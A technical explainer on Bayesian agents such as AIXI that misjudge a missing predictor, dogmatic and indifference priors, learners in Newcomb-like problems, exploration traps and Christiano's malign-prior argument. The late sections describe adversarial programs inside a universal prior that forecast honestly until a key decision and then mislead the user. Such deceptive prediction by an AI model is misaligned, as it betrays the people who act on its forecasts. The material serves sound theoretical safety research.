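The simulation can still involve an enormous number of runs. At position 19, the average for e = 0.05, three players generate 4^19 runs, or about 275 billion. But only 57 of these runs are different, three at each earlier position. Cooper and colleagues show that the expected running time is infinite if at least two of the programs have e below 1/2. If the programs store and reuse results, the expected running time becomes finite and grows only polynomially with 1/e, as long as the strategies are quick to compute.

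Cooper and colleagues prove that if these programs share random numbers, they can sustain almost all the payoffs that Tennenholtz's programs can. They can sustain any achievable set of payoffs in which each player gets more than the others could hold it down to. This is not true without shared random numbers.

An example with three pirates dividing 30 gold pieces illustrates the difference. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A lone defector takes 14 and leaves the others with nothing, but if two pirates hire a lawyer, everyone gets 9. Suppose the first pirate defects with probability 3/4, based on a random number that stays the same throughout its simulations. The other two can detect this only separately, so they often fail to hire lawyers at the same time. The first pirate gets more than 10 on average, so full cooperation isn't an equilibrium for this kind of program.

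Cooper and colleagues prove that programs based on simulation cannot achieve all of Tennenholtz's equilibria in general without shared random numbers. Nobody knows exactly which ones they can achieve, but they can achieve all of them in games where each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's move. These programs also don't need to prove anything about an opponent's code. Such proofs may be impossible if the opponent is a large neural network.

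### Which budget is larger

| Who has more computation | Is the predictor in the class? | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| The predictor, which runs the agent exactly | No, unless a cheaper program gives the same responses | The guarantees for realizable environments don't apply |
| The agent; the predictor uses a cheap regularity | Yes, if its program is short enough | The agent learns the rule, which may change the behaviour the predictor relied on |
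| The agent; the predictor approximates it and tries to counter its forecasts | Only if it stops succeeding as the agent learns | A deterministic predictor with weight w succeeds at most log₂(1/w) times |
| The agent, in matching pennies | Yes, if the opponent fits the limits on length and time | The agent learns to predict the opponent and wins |
| The agent, in Newcomb's problem | Yes | The agent two-boxes and gets 1,000, unless it settles its policy before working out the prediction |
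| Neither; each program runs the other | Not exactly, because a time limit cuts off long chains, but a cheaper program may give the same responses | With probability e of stopping at each run, two programs need 1/e runs on average |
| The agent is AIXI, with no limits | Not if the environment has to run AIXI in full | The class needs a different kind of hypothesis, such as machines with a reflective oracle |

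## Recognising how an agent fails when its predictor is missing

An agent whose hypothesis class lacks its predictor keeps updating as usual, and updating doesn't expose the problem unless the data refute every hypothesis. The agent also can't add the missing hypothesis, so the mistake lasts forever in the standard theory, as Fudenberg and Lanzani (2023) note. An observer has to detect it from the agent's forecasts, actions and rewards.

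### Which guarantees lapse

The guarantees for realizable environments require the agent's prior to give the true environment positive weight. Otherwise, they no longer limit the agent's forecast errors, and its probabilities need not approach the true ones. Results about groups of agents no longer apply either. For example, Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents come to play an equilibrium in which each policy is a best response to that agent's own beliefs, but the proof requires a grain of truth.

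The mixture's log loss (−log₂ of the probability given to what happened) is still at most log₂(1/w) bits higher than that of any hypothesis of weight w in the class. This bound is of little use if all the hypotheses predict badly.

Sometimes the posterior settles on the hypothesis closest to the truth. Suppose the class contains two coins, with chances 0.25 and 0.75 of a 1, and the real coin's chance is 0.6. Each 1 triples the odds in favour of the 0.75 coin, and each 0 divides them by three. After 60 ones and 40 zeros, even prior odds become 3^20, or about 3.5 billion to one. The agent is practically certain of a false hypothesis and its forecasts are off by 0.15, though it correctly predicts that 1s are more common.

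*Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (Shalizi, 2009) gives conditions under which the posterior converges even though every hypothesis is wrong and the data have complicated dependencies. *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped* (adamShimi, 2021) explains that this result relies on ergodicity, which roughly means that the process eventually settles into a fixed distribution. adamShimi doesn't expect the real world to settle until around its heat death. Ergodicity is especially hard to justify for a predictor, because its responses change with the agent's beliefs.

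When an agent's actions affect its data, the data can also appear to confirm a wrong model. Economists call the result a *Berk–Nash equilibrium*, which Fudenberg and Lanzani describe as one where agents' actions are a best response to beliefs that fit the resulting data as well as the model allows. An example is an agent that always takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem and correctly expects the opaque one to be empty.

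Now suppose that all the agent's hypotheses give the box a fixed probability of being full, whatever the agent does. The agent one-boxes by accident in 5 percent of rounds, and the predictor foresees the accidents. The box is full only in those rounds, so the agent estimates a probability of 0.05. It therefore values one-boxing at 50,000 and two-boxing at 51,000, but one-boxing actually pays 1,000,000 and two-boxing pays 1,000. The agent's forecast matches the overall frequency of full boxes, so the error is visible only when the one-boxing and two-boxing rounds are examined separately.

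### Two coins and an environment that counters them

Suppose the same two coins each have a prior weight of 0.5, and the environment always emits the bit to which the mixture assigns the lower probability, or a 1 if the probabilities are equal.

| Round | Weight of the 0.75 coin | Forecast for a 1 | Bit emitted | Probability given to that bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0 | 0.375 |
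| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0 | 0.375 |

The data alternate 1, 0, 1, 0, and the weight switches between 0.5 and 0.75 forever. The mixture assigns each pair of bits a probability of 0.5 × 0.375 = 0.1875, while a fair coin assigns it 0.25. After 100 bits, the fair coin's probability for the data is about 1.8 million times the mixture's.

The surviving guarantee holds throughout. Either coin alone assigns each pair probability 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875, so the mixture does exactly as well as its best hypothesis.

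Adding a fair coin to the class stops the cycling. If its prior weight is 0.01, its weight relative to the other two grows by a factor of 4/3 with every pair of bits, and it has more than half the total weight after 16 pairs. The forecasts then settle towards 0.5, but the agent still hasn't learned that the bits alternate, and it keeps losing one bit per round. Adding the hypothesis "1, 0, 1, 0 and so on" doesn't help either, because it tips the first forecast towards 1. The environment then starts with a 0, which immediately refutes the new hypothesis.

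An environment that doesn't react to the agent can produce more extreme beliefs than the countering environment, where the odds never exceed three to one. If the data come from a fair coin and the class again has only the two biased ones, the odds are 3 to the power of the difference between the number of 1s and 0s. After 100 tosses this difference is typically about 10, which makes the odds about 59,000 to one in favour of one of the two wrong coins. The favoured coin keeps changing at random, and between changes the agent is usually very confident in whichever one it favours.

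### A joint model that may not learn to copy

In these examples, the missing process produces the observations. When an agent has a joint model, which also predicts its own actions, the missing process may be the agent itself. Joint AIXI is an example. Its mixture covers all lower semicomputable distributions over whole histories of actions, observations and rewards, but its own actions may follow no pattern that these hypotheses describe. Wyeth and Hutter therefore treat the actions as if an adversary had chosen them.

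In the copying environment, the agent chooses 0 or 1 and the reward equals the action, so the history is a string of doubled bits, such as 11 00 00 11. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane had already studied such strings in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (2011), where they remarked that any child would soon learn to predict the second bit of each pair. They proved that Solomonoff's universal mixture can fail to learn this. For some sequence of doubled bits, the probability it assigns to the correct second bit falls short of 1 by at least some fixed amount, infinitely often.

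Wyeth and Hutter conclude that for some sequence of actions, the joint mixture's probability for all the rewards so far tends to zero. For example, if it gave the reward a probability of 0.9 in each of a hundred rounds, its probability for all the rewards would fall below 0.00003. AIXI's mixture takes the actions as given, so its probability for the rewards never drops below the prior weight of the copying rule.

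The lost probability does not go to the wrong bit. Some programs in the mixture stop producing output, so the mixture always reserves some probability for the sequence ending. Lattimore and colleagues exploit this as follows:

1. Pick a number n and run the ever-improving approximation of the mixture.
2. Whenever the probability of the current string followed by some bit passes 2^−n, append the opposite bit.
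3. Each extension costs the string at least 2^−n of its probability, so the process must stop. From then on, neither continuation has a probability above 2^−n.

A short program can produce this string from n, so the string has a much higher probability than its two continuations. With n = 30, the continuations have a combined probability of at most 2^−29, while the string has a probability of roughly 2^−10, up to a constant factor. After the string, the mixture therefore assigns a probability close to 1 to there being no more bits. Lattimore and colleagues join infinitely many of these strings together and double each bit.

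*Normalizing* the mixture removes the reserve by dividing the probability of each of the two continuations by their sum, so that they add up to one. Lattimore and colleagues prove that the normalized mixture eventually predicts every bit that a computable rule fixes, however chaotic the other bits are. Wyeth and Hutter apply this result to agents. If an environment in AIXI's class is deterministic, the normalized joint model's probability for the correct response converges to 1 for any sequence of actions.

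The failure theorem describes a worst case, and nobody knows whether joint AIXI would fail on its own actions. The harmful sequence is incomputable and depends on the details of the mixture. In the copying environment, an agent that always chooses 1 gets the highest possible reward and produces an endless run of 1s, which the joint mixture learns easily. Joint AIXI would reproduce the theorem's conditions only if it chose a very odd sequence of 0s and 1s, forgoing reward each time it chose 0.

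Wyeth and Hutter also describe a mixture that does at least as well as AIXI's, up to a constant factor. It starts from the same joint hypotheses but updates their weights only on how well they predict observations and rewards, not actions. It therefore learns the copying rule without normalization.

### How fast the normalized model learns

Normalization restores learning in the limit, but not AIXI's speed. In *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026) prove that the squares of the normalized mixture's errors on a computable pattern have a finite sum, but the errors themselves may not. For example, if the errors were 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, their sum would be about 14 after a million rounds and would keep growing without limit, while the sum of their squares would never exceed 1.65.

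Badly chosen actions can again make the total error grow like this, even if the environment always responds with 0. If a k-bit program computes the responses, an action-conditioned mixture keeps the total below k × ln 2 plus a constant. For a 100-bit program, that bound is about 69 plus the constant.

Bauwens and Kuznetsov also check the two earlier theorems. The positive theorem relied on an unpublished result for which they could find no public proof, but their own bounds imply the same convergence without it. They think the negative theorem holds for only some universal mixtures, so joint AIXI's failure may depend on which mixture the designer picks.

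The results above concern deterministic rules. Whether the normalized mixture also learns rules with random outcomes has been an open question since 2011, and Wyeth and Hutter doubt that it does. In *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, Kusum (2026) proves that a different mixture does learn them. Its hypotheses can consult a *reflective oracle*, which answers questions about machines that use the same oracle. The proof compares the mixture with a hypothesis that follows the rule wherever it applies and copies the mixture's own forecasts everywhere else. Kusum's class contains this hypothesis, but AIXI's class is not guaranteed to contain the equivalent one, because the forecasts of AIXI's mixture are harder to compute than the hypotheses in its class.

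Under Kusum's bound, if the rule's description and a fixed constant total 100 bits, the forecasts stray more than 0.1 from what the rule allows in at most about 3,500 rounds on average. The mixture is also calibrated on every sequence, meaning that its forecasts in any given range match the observed frequencies as long as it keeps making forecasts there. This doesn't contradict Oakes and Dawid, whose argument depends on a sharp boundary at 50 percent, whereas Kusum's test gives forecasts gradually less weight as they approach the edge of the range.

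### Learners that value actions

Most learning agents in practical use are not Bayesian, but they can lack a predictor in a similar way. Bell and colleagues study what *value-based* learners do when the reward depends on the agent's policy, as in their versions of Newcomb's problem and Death in Damascus. These learners estimate the future reward of each action in each situation, without taking the policy as an input, and increasingly take the action with the highest estimate.

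Suppose an agent tries every action infinitely often, and its estimates become accurate if its policy settles. Bell and colleagues prove that it can then settle only on a *ratifiable* policy, meaning one where every action the agent takes has the highest expected reward given that the agent follows that policy. In their Newcomb problem, the only ratifiable policy is to two-box every time, which earns 5 per round, while one-boxing every time would earn 10. In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time, which is also the best policy.

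Several policies may be ratifiable. Suppose the agent plays against an opponent who uses the same policy, and they get 2 each if both choose a, 1 each if both choose b, and nothing otherwise. Always choosing a is ratifiable, but so are always choosing b and choosing a with probability 1/3. A learner that settles on b gets half of what it would get by settling on a.

A learner that stops exploring has to meet a weaker condition, because only the actions it still takes must be equally good. Any deterministic policy meets this condition, so the learner might settle on one-boxing, but only because it has stopped trying two-boxing.

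Some learners never settle on a policy. Bell and colleagues prove that a ratifiable policy always exists if the rewards and the environment's responses vary continuously with the policy, but a learner may be unable to reach it. An *ε-greedy* learner usually takes the action with the highest estimated reward, but tries another with small probability ε. In Death in Damascus, it can't choose each city with equal probability, so it can't converge. With ε = 0.01, it chooses its preferred city 99 percent of the time and earns an average of 20 × 0.99 × 0.01 ≈ 0.2 per round, whereas tossing a coin would earn an average of 5.

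*Softmax* learners can mix more evenly, because an action's probability rises smoothly with its estimate. A "temperature" that falls over time controls how strongly they favour the action with the best estimate. To test convergence, Bell and colleagues changed Death in Damascus so that an agent that meets Death in Aleppo still gets 5. Fleeing with probability 2/3 is then the best policy and the only ratifiable one. They set the temperature in round n to n^−α and ran 20,000 simulations for each value of α they tested, or 510,000 for each value between 0.5 and 0.55. A run counted as converged if the learner valued fleeing at 5.5 or more after 5,000 rounds. Fleeing is worth about 6.7 under the best policy and 5 if the agent always flees. The learners converged reliably if the temperature fell slowly enough, and the curve of convergence rate against α had an unexplained kink at 0.5.

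Slow cooling isn't always enough to make a softmax learner's policy converge. In a three-action game called the Repellor Problem, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each action with equal probability, but a softmax learner close to that policy tends to move away from it. Bell and colleagues prove that the learner's policy converges with probability zero.

Bell and colleagues found similar behaviour in rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who chooses moves with the learner's own probabilities. The learner gets 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −10 for a loss. When it mostly plays rock, so does the opponent, so the learner's occasional paper usually wins. The learner then switches to paper, later to scissors, and then back to rock. In five runs of an ε-greedy learner with ε = 0.01, the time between switches kept growing, as expected, because the learner's estimates were averages over its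 whole history and a longer history takes longer to outweigh. Five softmax runs also fit the conjecture that the policy never converges, but Bell and colleagues have no proof for this game.

The learner may still be switching between actions even if the overall share of each action becomes stable. For learners that become nearly deterministic in single-situation problems, Bell and colleagues prove that all the actions with a lasting share must earn the same when played constantly. If there are several such actions, then while the learner is mostly playing any one of them, some other action must look at least as good, or the learner would have no reason to switch.

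Alexander and colleagues study a more general setting, in which the environment can simulate the agent. Their software gives the environment untrained copies of the agent, and the environment can train these on an altered history, such as one where every reward was zero. A designer can use the same method to build test predictors. Bell and colleagues suggest learners that estimate the value of whole policies as a possible solution, but leave open how practical these would be.

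### Signs to look for

**Beliefs that keep cycling** suggest that the true environment is missing from the agent's hypothesis class. A Bayesian agent's current weight for a hypothesis equals the average weight it expects to have later. If the weight is 0.5, the agent can assign a probability of at most 2/3 to the weight ever reaching 0.75, because a higher probability would push the average above 0.5. The agent's probability for k separate rises from 0.5 or below to 0.75 or above is therefore at most (2/3)^k. That is under 2 percent for ten rises and about 3 in 10,000 for twenty, which the two-coin agent completes within 40 bits. If the true environment is in the class with prior weight w, the real probability of these rises is at most 1/w times the agent's probability.

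**Steady regret.** One test compares the agent's total log loss with that of a simple rival forecaster chosen in advance, such as a fair coin. By the agent's own probabilities, the chance that the rival's loss is ever at least b bits lower is at most 2^−b. In the two-coin example, the fair coin's loss is 20 bits lower after 98 rounds, an event with less than a one-in-a-million chance by those same probabilities.

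Regret about rewards is harder to measure, because you can't rely on the agent's records. A learner that nearly always two-boxes in Bell and colleagues' problem will find the opaque box empty most times it tries one-boxing, since the predictor responds to its policy. To measure the regret, you have to actually run the alternative policy and compare the average rewards.

Grouping the agent's forecasts by what has just changed, such as its favoured hypothesis or its usual action, reveals overconfidence after each switch. After every 1, the two-coin agent gives another 1 a probability of 0.625, but another 1 never follows. Each action also needs a separate check, because the agent that one-boxes by accident looks well calibrated when its actions are pooled.

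An environment can produce any of these signs without predicting anything, as the fair coin does with the two biased hypotheses. You can tell the difference by freezing the agent's weights and letting the environment continue. If you freeze the two-coin agent just after a 1, its forecast stays at 0.625 and the countering environment emits 0 in every round, whereas a source that was merely alternating would keep alternating. The test works only if the predictor reads the agent's current state. A predictor that runs its own copy of the original program will respond to what the unfrozen agent would have believed, so you would have to freeze that copy too.

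## Checking the prior for dogmatic and adversarial hypotheses

Putting the predictor in the agent's hypothesis class restores the guarantees for realizable environments, but those guarantees cover only forecasts about the actions the agent actually takes. The prior also determines what the agent expects from actions it has never tried. If the agent expects disaster from them, it never tries them, so its experience can't correct the belief. A class as large as AIXI's may raise a second problem, because the class contains programs that could forecast well for years and then fail at an important moment.

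### A prior that holds the agent to one policy

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, construct a *dogmatic prior*, which makes AIXI expect disaster if it departs from one particular policy. They start with an ordinary AIXI mixture ξ and any computable policy π, however bad, and proceed as follows:

1. Define an environment ν that produces observations and rewards exactly as ξ does while the agent follows π. After the first action that π would not have taken, ν pays 0 forever.
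2. Check that ν is in AIXI's class. It is, because ξ is lower semicomputable and a program can calculate π's action after any history, so it can detect the first departure.
3. Choose a small positive number ε and form a new mixture, ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ.

The new mixture still gives every environment in the class a positive weight, so it is also a universal mixture, like ξ. When rescaled to add up to one, the two weights are 1/(1 + ε) for ν and ε/(1 + ε) for ξ. With ε = 1/9, these are 0.9 and 0.1.

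Leike and Hutter scale values to lie between 0 and 1. A departure from π therefore has a value of at most

0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1

The value of following π is its expected reward under ξ, because ν and ξ agree as long as the agent follows π. The agent therefore keeps to π whenever this expected reward is more than 0.1. Every observation on this path has the same probability under ν and ξ, so the weight of ν stays at 0.9 forever.

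The general theorem holds for every computable policy π, every universal mixture ξ and every ε > 0. For each choice of these, there is a universal mixture ξ′ under which π's action is the only optimal one after any history that is consistent with π and at which π's expected future reward under ξ is greater than ε.

In the two-button machine, the right button gives a reward of 1 half the time. Suppose π is "always press right" and ξ assigns probability close to 1 to the left button giving a reward of 1 with probability 0.9. Under the dogmatic prior, pressing left is worth about 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so the agent presses right forever. Looking further ahead doesn't help, because the agent thinks that trying the left button would probably lose it all its future rewards.

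The agent does depart if it expects little enough reward from staying, for example if the right button wears out and its expected reward under ξ drops to 0.05. If pressing left then gives a reward of 1, ν is refuted immediately. A reward of 0 raises ν's weight to about 0.99, but under ν all remaining actions yield 0, so from then on the agent chooses as one with the ordinary mixture would.

The same can happen when the class contains a predictor. In the repeated Newcomb game where the predictor bases its prediction on the previous round, a short program describes the predictor exactly. If rewards are scaled so that 1,001,000 dollars counts as 1, always two-boxing is worth about 0.001, and a weight of 0.9 on ν may not be enough to keep the agent two-boxing. A weight of 0.9995 is enough, because departing from two-boxing is then worth at most 0.0005. The agent then two-boxes and gets 1,000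 dollars in every round, even though its class contains the correct hypothesis.

One can check a prior for this problem by choosing a policy and adding up the current weight W of all hypotheses that give no reward after a departure from it. The expected value of departing is then at most 1 − W. If the agent expects more than that from following the policy, it will not depart.

### A prior that makes every action look equal

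Leike and Hutter also construct an *indifference prior* for an agent that cares only about its first m steps. They change the reference machine so that each program begins with m extra bits, one for each step. If the agent has two actions, a 1 swaps them at that step and a 0 leaves them unchanged.

If m = 20, each original program now has 2^20 (about a million) versions of the same length, one for each pattern of swaps. Averaged over all patterns, the probabilities of the observations and rewards don't depend on the actions. Learning doesn't help, because the agent can't use the swap at one step to predict the swap at the next. Every policy is therefore optimal, and AIXI's actions depend only on how its programmer breaks ties.

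You could try to avoid these priors by allowing only natural reference machines. One proposal is that the chosen machine and some standard machine must be able to simulate each other with short programs. This excludes the indifference prior when m is large, since simulating the standard machine on the modified one takes m extra bits, but it doesn't exclude every dogmatic prior. With ε = 1/9, simulating the standard machine on the dogmatic one takes only 4 extra bits, and simulation in the other direction takes a short program if π has a short description. The proposal also leaves open which machine should be the standard. Leike and Hutter mention that Markus Müller earlier tried to derive a natural machine from the lengths of the programs machines need to simulate one another, but the distribution he was looking for doesn't exist.

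### What remains of AIXI's optimality

For pure prediction, the choice of reference machine matters much less. If a different machine makes the true program 50 bits longer, the bound on the number of wrong forecasts of a deterministic sequence rises by 50. The forecaster's beliefs don't affect which data it receives, so Solomonoff induction succeeds in the long run even with a terrible machine, as Leike notes. AIXI lacks this guarantee because its prior affects which data it collects.

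Earlier work credited AIXI with two kinds of optimality, one of which is based on *Legg–Hutter intelligence*, the average value a policy achieves across all environments in the class, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score if it uses the same prior as the measure. Leike and Hutter prove that when these priors differ, AIXI's score can be arbitrarily close to the minimum. They also prove that for any computable policy, even one that does nothing, the measure's prior can be chosen to put the policy's score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

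The other is *Pareto optimality*. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal in AIXI's class. Suppose a second policy does better than π in some environment. The two must then choose different actions after some history, and the class contains an environment that produces this history and then gives reward 1 forever for π's action and 0 forever for any other. The second policy does worse than π there, so π is still Pareto optimal.

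A dogmatic prior can also make AIXI fail at simple tasks. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and the policy π predicts only every third bit correctly. With a prior that is dogmatic about π, AIXI averages a reward of 1/3 per bit, while a random guesser averages 1/2.

Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, dependent on the choice of universal Turing machine. They prove that bad priors exist but don't estimate how likely a designer is to choose one by accident. You can run the check directly on W for a finite class, but not for AIXI's class, because its mixture is incomputable.

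### Two players who never change

Leike and colleagues apply the dogmatic prior to two agents playing matching pennies. Neither knows the rules or that it is playing against another agent. The first agent wins if the pennies match, and a win gives a reward of 1.

The first agent's prior is dogmatic about repeating A, A, B, and the second's about always playing A.

| Round | First agent | Second agent | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
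|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | A | A | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | B | A | 0 | 1 |

The pattern repeats, so they average 2/3 and 1/3. Both could do better. Against an opponent who always plays A, the first agent would win every round by playing A every time. The second agent would win every round by playing B, B, A.

The first agent can see from its record that playing A more often would seem to be an improvement, since A has always given a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0. But playing A in a third round would be a departure, and the agent's prior gives a high probability to receiving nothing after a departure. If each round counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, the value of continuing is always at least about 0.63 for the first agent and 0.30 for the second. The agents may underestimate these values early on, but their estimates converge to the truth. Some positive ε is therefore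 below every estimate they make, and the theorem applies with that ε.

Each agent has the other in its class, so each has a grain of truth. But Kalai and Lehrer's theorem doesn't apply, because it requires the players to know the game. If these agents knew the payoffs of matching pennies, they could work out what an untried action would earn against a predictable opponent. They have to learn the payoffs too, and their priors keep them from taking the actions that would reveal those payoffs. Leike and colleagues conclude that without further assumptions about the prior, no meaningful convergence result is possible for Bayesian agents in unknown multi-agent environments.

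### Programs that contain reasoners

A dogmatic prior requires someone to choose an odd reference machine. But Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in a 2016 blog post that even an ordinary universal prior may be "malign" because some of its short programs contain intelligent beings with their own goals. His argument prompted many replies, including Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) and nostalgebraist's *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024).

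Christiano retells the argument as a story in the comments on *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*. Its steps are:

1. A very short program can simulate a whole universe with simple physics. Christiano imagines one that fits in a Turing machine with 22 states.
2. Over a long enough time, a civilization evolves in this universe. The program needs no extra bits to describe it, because the physics produces it.
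3. The inhabitants discover that their physics is a short program. They infer that someone elsewhere may be using a universal prior in which their universe is one of the hypotheses.
4. They work out who might use such a prior for important decisions and what data those users would have. They then reproduce the data in places where a program might read its output from their universe.
5. A program that reads from one of these places has predicted the user's data correctly, so it keeps its weight. When an important decision comes, the inhabitants change the output to influence the user.

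Even if the inhabitants would try this with probability 1 percent, the hypothesis loses only about 7 bits of weight.

*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes a use of the prior that would be vulnerable to this. People use the predictor to predict what a human in a sealed room would write after thinking for a year, then act on the prediction.

Suppose the true program for the data is 1,000 bits long and an adversarial one is 990 bits long. Both predict every bit correctly up to the decision, so the adversarial program keeps its initial advantage of 1,024 to one (2^10). If the other hypotheses have negligible weight, the mixture gives the adversarial forecast a probability of about 99.9 percent. The forecast is wrong and the program loses all its weight, but the user has already acted. This doesn't violate the guarantee for realizable environments, which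 permits up to 1,000 wrong forecasts here and doesn't limit when they occur.

### Why the adversarial program might be shorter

It isn't obvious that a program containing a whole civilization could be shorter than an honest one. The latest substantial treatment is Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025). Wyeth had previously rejected the argument. In his terms, the person using the prior lives in Predictoria, and the civilization trying to influence that universe lives in Adversaria.

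The honest hypothesis has to describe Predictoria's physics and also where in that universe the data come from. Solomonoff induction doesn't assume that a computer or robot collects the data. Under its prior, the observations could come from the inside of a star or a random cloud of dust, so the program needs extra bits to specify one particular sensor. Adversaria's inhabitants care only about influencing decision makers, so their simulations concentrate on planets with intelligent life. The adversarial program avoids most of the bits needed to find such a planet, but has to describe Adversaria's physics. Wyeth thinks it is unclear which takes more bits.

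Wei Dai, whom Wyeth quotes, gives a version in which both universes have the same physics. Adversaria runs a trillion physical reconstructions of Predictoria. Each has roughly the same weight as the original, so together they have about as much weight as a single program 40 bits shorter than the original's. Adversaria can also stop a simulation after interfering with it and start another from an untouched copy, so the simulations needn't lose weight as Predictoria collects more data.

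Wyeth replies that each such hypothesis must also specify when the interference happens. Fewer than 1,024 moments have a description shorter than 10 bits, so easily described moments must become rare as time passes. Predictoria should therefore eventually learn that nobody will interfere. But these descriptions lengthen very slowly, and Wyeth accepts that the possibility of interference could affect decisions, especially important ones, for many years.

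### Objections and replies

**The inhabitants can't see their output.** A critic in the exchange with Christiano points out that nothing inside the simulated universe reveals how the program turns its state into output. In the critic's example, the rule has 80 parts with three equally likely options each. The inhabitants would therefore have a 1 in 3^80 chance of guessing the right rule (about 127 bits), however intelligent they are.

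Christiano answers that they don't have to find the one right rule, because they can influence many possible outputs at once, for example with extremely energetic physics experiments, giant structures or vast numbers of cameras. The honest hypothesis also needs an unusual rule, one that reads off a particular camera on Earth. He grants that this camera has the advantage of coming earlier in history, when less is going on, but thinks the effect is small. The two sides disagree about the relative lengths of programs that neither has written.

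**Simulation takes too much computation.** To influence a user, the inhabitants need to know roughly what the user's predictor will do. nostalgebraist argues that this requires a gap between the computing power needed to use the prior and that needed to understand it well enough to control it. A commenter replies that such gaps are common, because different algorithms can solve the same problem with very different efficiency. The adversarial program must use a more efficient method than the predictor that contains it. Similarly, a predictor can use much less computation than the agent it predicts by exploiting a regularity in the agent's behaviour, but this works only if such a regularity exists.

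**Simpler hypotheses compete.** Wyeth lists requirements for both Adversaria and Predictoria. Adversaria's physics must be simple and produce intelligent life without a special description, since a program that described intelligence directly could use the same description to find the sensor in Predictoria. The life must evolve early, because specifying a very late time takes more bits. It must also care about influencing other universes and have enough computing power to simulate them. Predictoria must be computable and preferably simple, yet reasoning about Adversaria must be possible within it. Each requirement reduces the total weight of adversarial programs, though nobody knows by how much.

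A real reasoner can't consider programs of unlimited length and running time. One commenter on Wyeth's post proposes limiting both, which keeps the same kind of bound on total errors. Another commenter objects that the time limit would usually exclude a full simulation of our universe, so the predictor might instead find a program that is an efficient learner with its own goals. That program could wait to make a harmful forecast, or make false forecasts about actions the agent is unlikely to take. The error bound doesn't count forecasts about untried actions, so the bounded version shares this weakness with the dogmatic prior.

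**A better decision theory might not protect the agent.** An agent could resolve never to give in to simulators, which would remove their reason to simulate it. The reply in the same discussion is that an agent needs beliefs to recognize its situation, and those beliefs come from the prior. If its model of the world simply forecasts disaster after most actions, the agent doesn't see that a simulator is threatening it.

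Wyeth concludes that Christiano's argument has no obvious logical flaw, but the universal prior probably isn't malign in practice. Any real machine has to use an approximation of the prior, and he doesn't know whether the argument applies to approximations. The problem with the dogmatic prior is better established, because Leike and Hutter prove that it misleads the agent, while Christiano's argument depends on guesses about which programs are short.

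### Exploration and irreversible mistakes

Extra exploration can overcome a dogmatic prior. In *Thompson sampling*, the agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its current weights, follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a period, and then draws again. If ν has a weight of 0.9, the agent draws another hypothesis in about one period out of ten. If all the other hypotheses favour the left button, the agent will more likely than not press it within seven periods. The first reward it gets from that button eliminates ν.

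Leike and colleagues use the result that Thompson sampling is *asymptotically optimal in mean*, meaning that in every environment in the class, the expected difference between the best value still available and the value of the agent's policy goes to zero. If several agents use Thompson sampling with this class, their play also converges to an approximate Nash equilibrium.

Suppose ν is true and pressing left ends all rewards. Thompson sampling eventually presses left and then gets 0 forever, while the dogmatic agent keeps getting 0.5. Thompson sampling still counts as optimal from then on, because it is compared only with the reward still available, and no policy could do better after that press. If the left button instead gives 0.9, Thompson sampling approaches 0.9 and the dogmatic agent still gets 0.5. By the agent's own probabilities, trying left has an expected value of about 0.09, so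 adding exploration makes sense only if the designer doesn't trust the prior.

Random exploration can't avoid this choice. Suppose the agent presses the left button in round n with probability 1/(n + 1). There is a 1 percent chance that it hasn't pressed left after 99 rounds, and it is certain to press left eventually. It will therefore discover the button if it is good, but it will also fall into the trap if the button is bad. If the probability is 1/(n + 1)² instead, there is a 50 percent chance that the agent never presses left, which halves its chances of both finding a good button and falling into a trap.

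| Method | What it guarantees | Risk from irreversible mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian planning alone | The agent learns the value of the policy it follows | It may avoid a safe action forever because its prior makes the action look dangerous |
| Thompson sampling | The expected shortfall from the best remaining value goes to zero | It may draw a hypothesis that recommends a disastrous action |
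| BayesExp, a Bayesian agent with added exploration | The shortfall, averaged over time, goes to zero | It takes actions that it expects to be extremely costly or dangerous |
| Random exploration that never dies out | Every action available often enough gets tried | It eventually makes any mistake that stays available |

Leike and Hutter discuss BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore introduced in 2013. They doubt that its kind of optimality is a good goal, because an agent can achieve it by getting stuck in a trap. They also note an exception in which Bayesian planning approaches the best possible value without extra exploration. This happens if the class contains only environments whose states the agent can observe and always return to, and if the agent looks further and further ahead over time. The first condition rules out irreversible mistakes.

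Exploration is also less informative when a predictor responds to the agent's policy. Agents using logical induction have the same problem because they rely on random exploration.

Exploration does little against an adversarial program that forecasts correctly until the decision. In the example with programs of 990 and 1,000 bits, Thompson sampling would draw the adversarial one 1,024 times out of 1,025. A designer could forbid any action that leads to disaster under some hypothesis with a weight of at least 1 in 10,000. The true program has a weight of about 1 in 1,025, so this rule would prevent the harm. But it would also let a dogmatic hypothesis control the agent with a weight of only 1 in 10,000, compared with the nearly one half needed under ordinary Bayesian planning in the two-button example.

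## Building a class that contains its own agents with reflective oracles

Checking the prior is only useful if the class contains the predictor, and AIXI's class can't contain an environment that runs AIXI in full. In 2016, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein built a class that contains its own agents. Its hypotheses are programs that can consult a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that use the same device.

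### Why a halting oracle does not help

An agent with a halting oracle can work out what any ordinary program does, but the oracle can't answer questions about machines that use it, such as the agent itself. If it could, you could write a machine that queries the oracle about whether the machine will stop, then runs forever if the answer is yes and stops if the answer is no, so either answer would be false.

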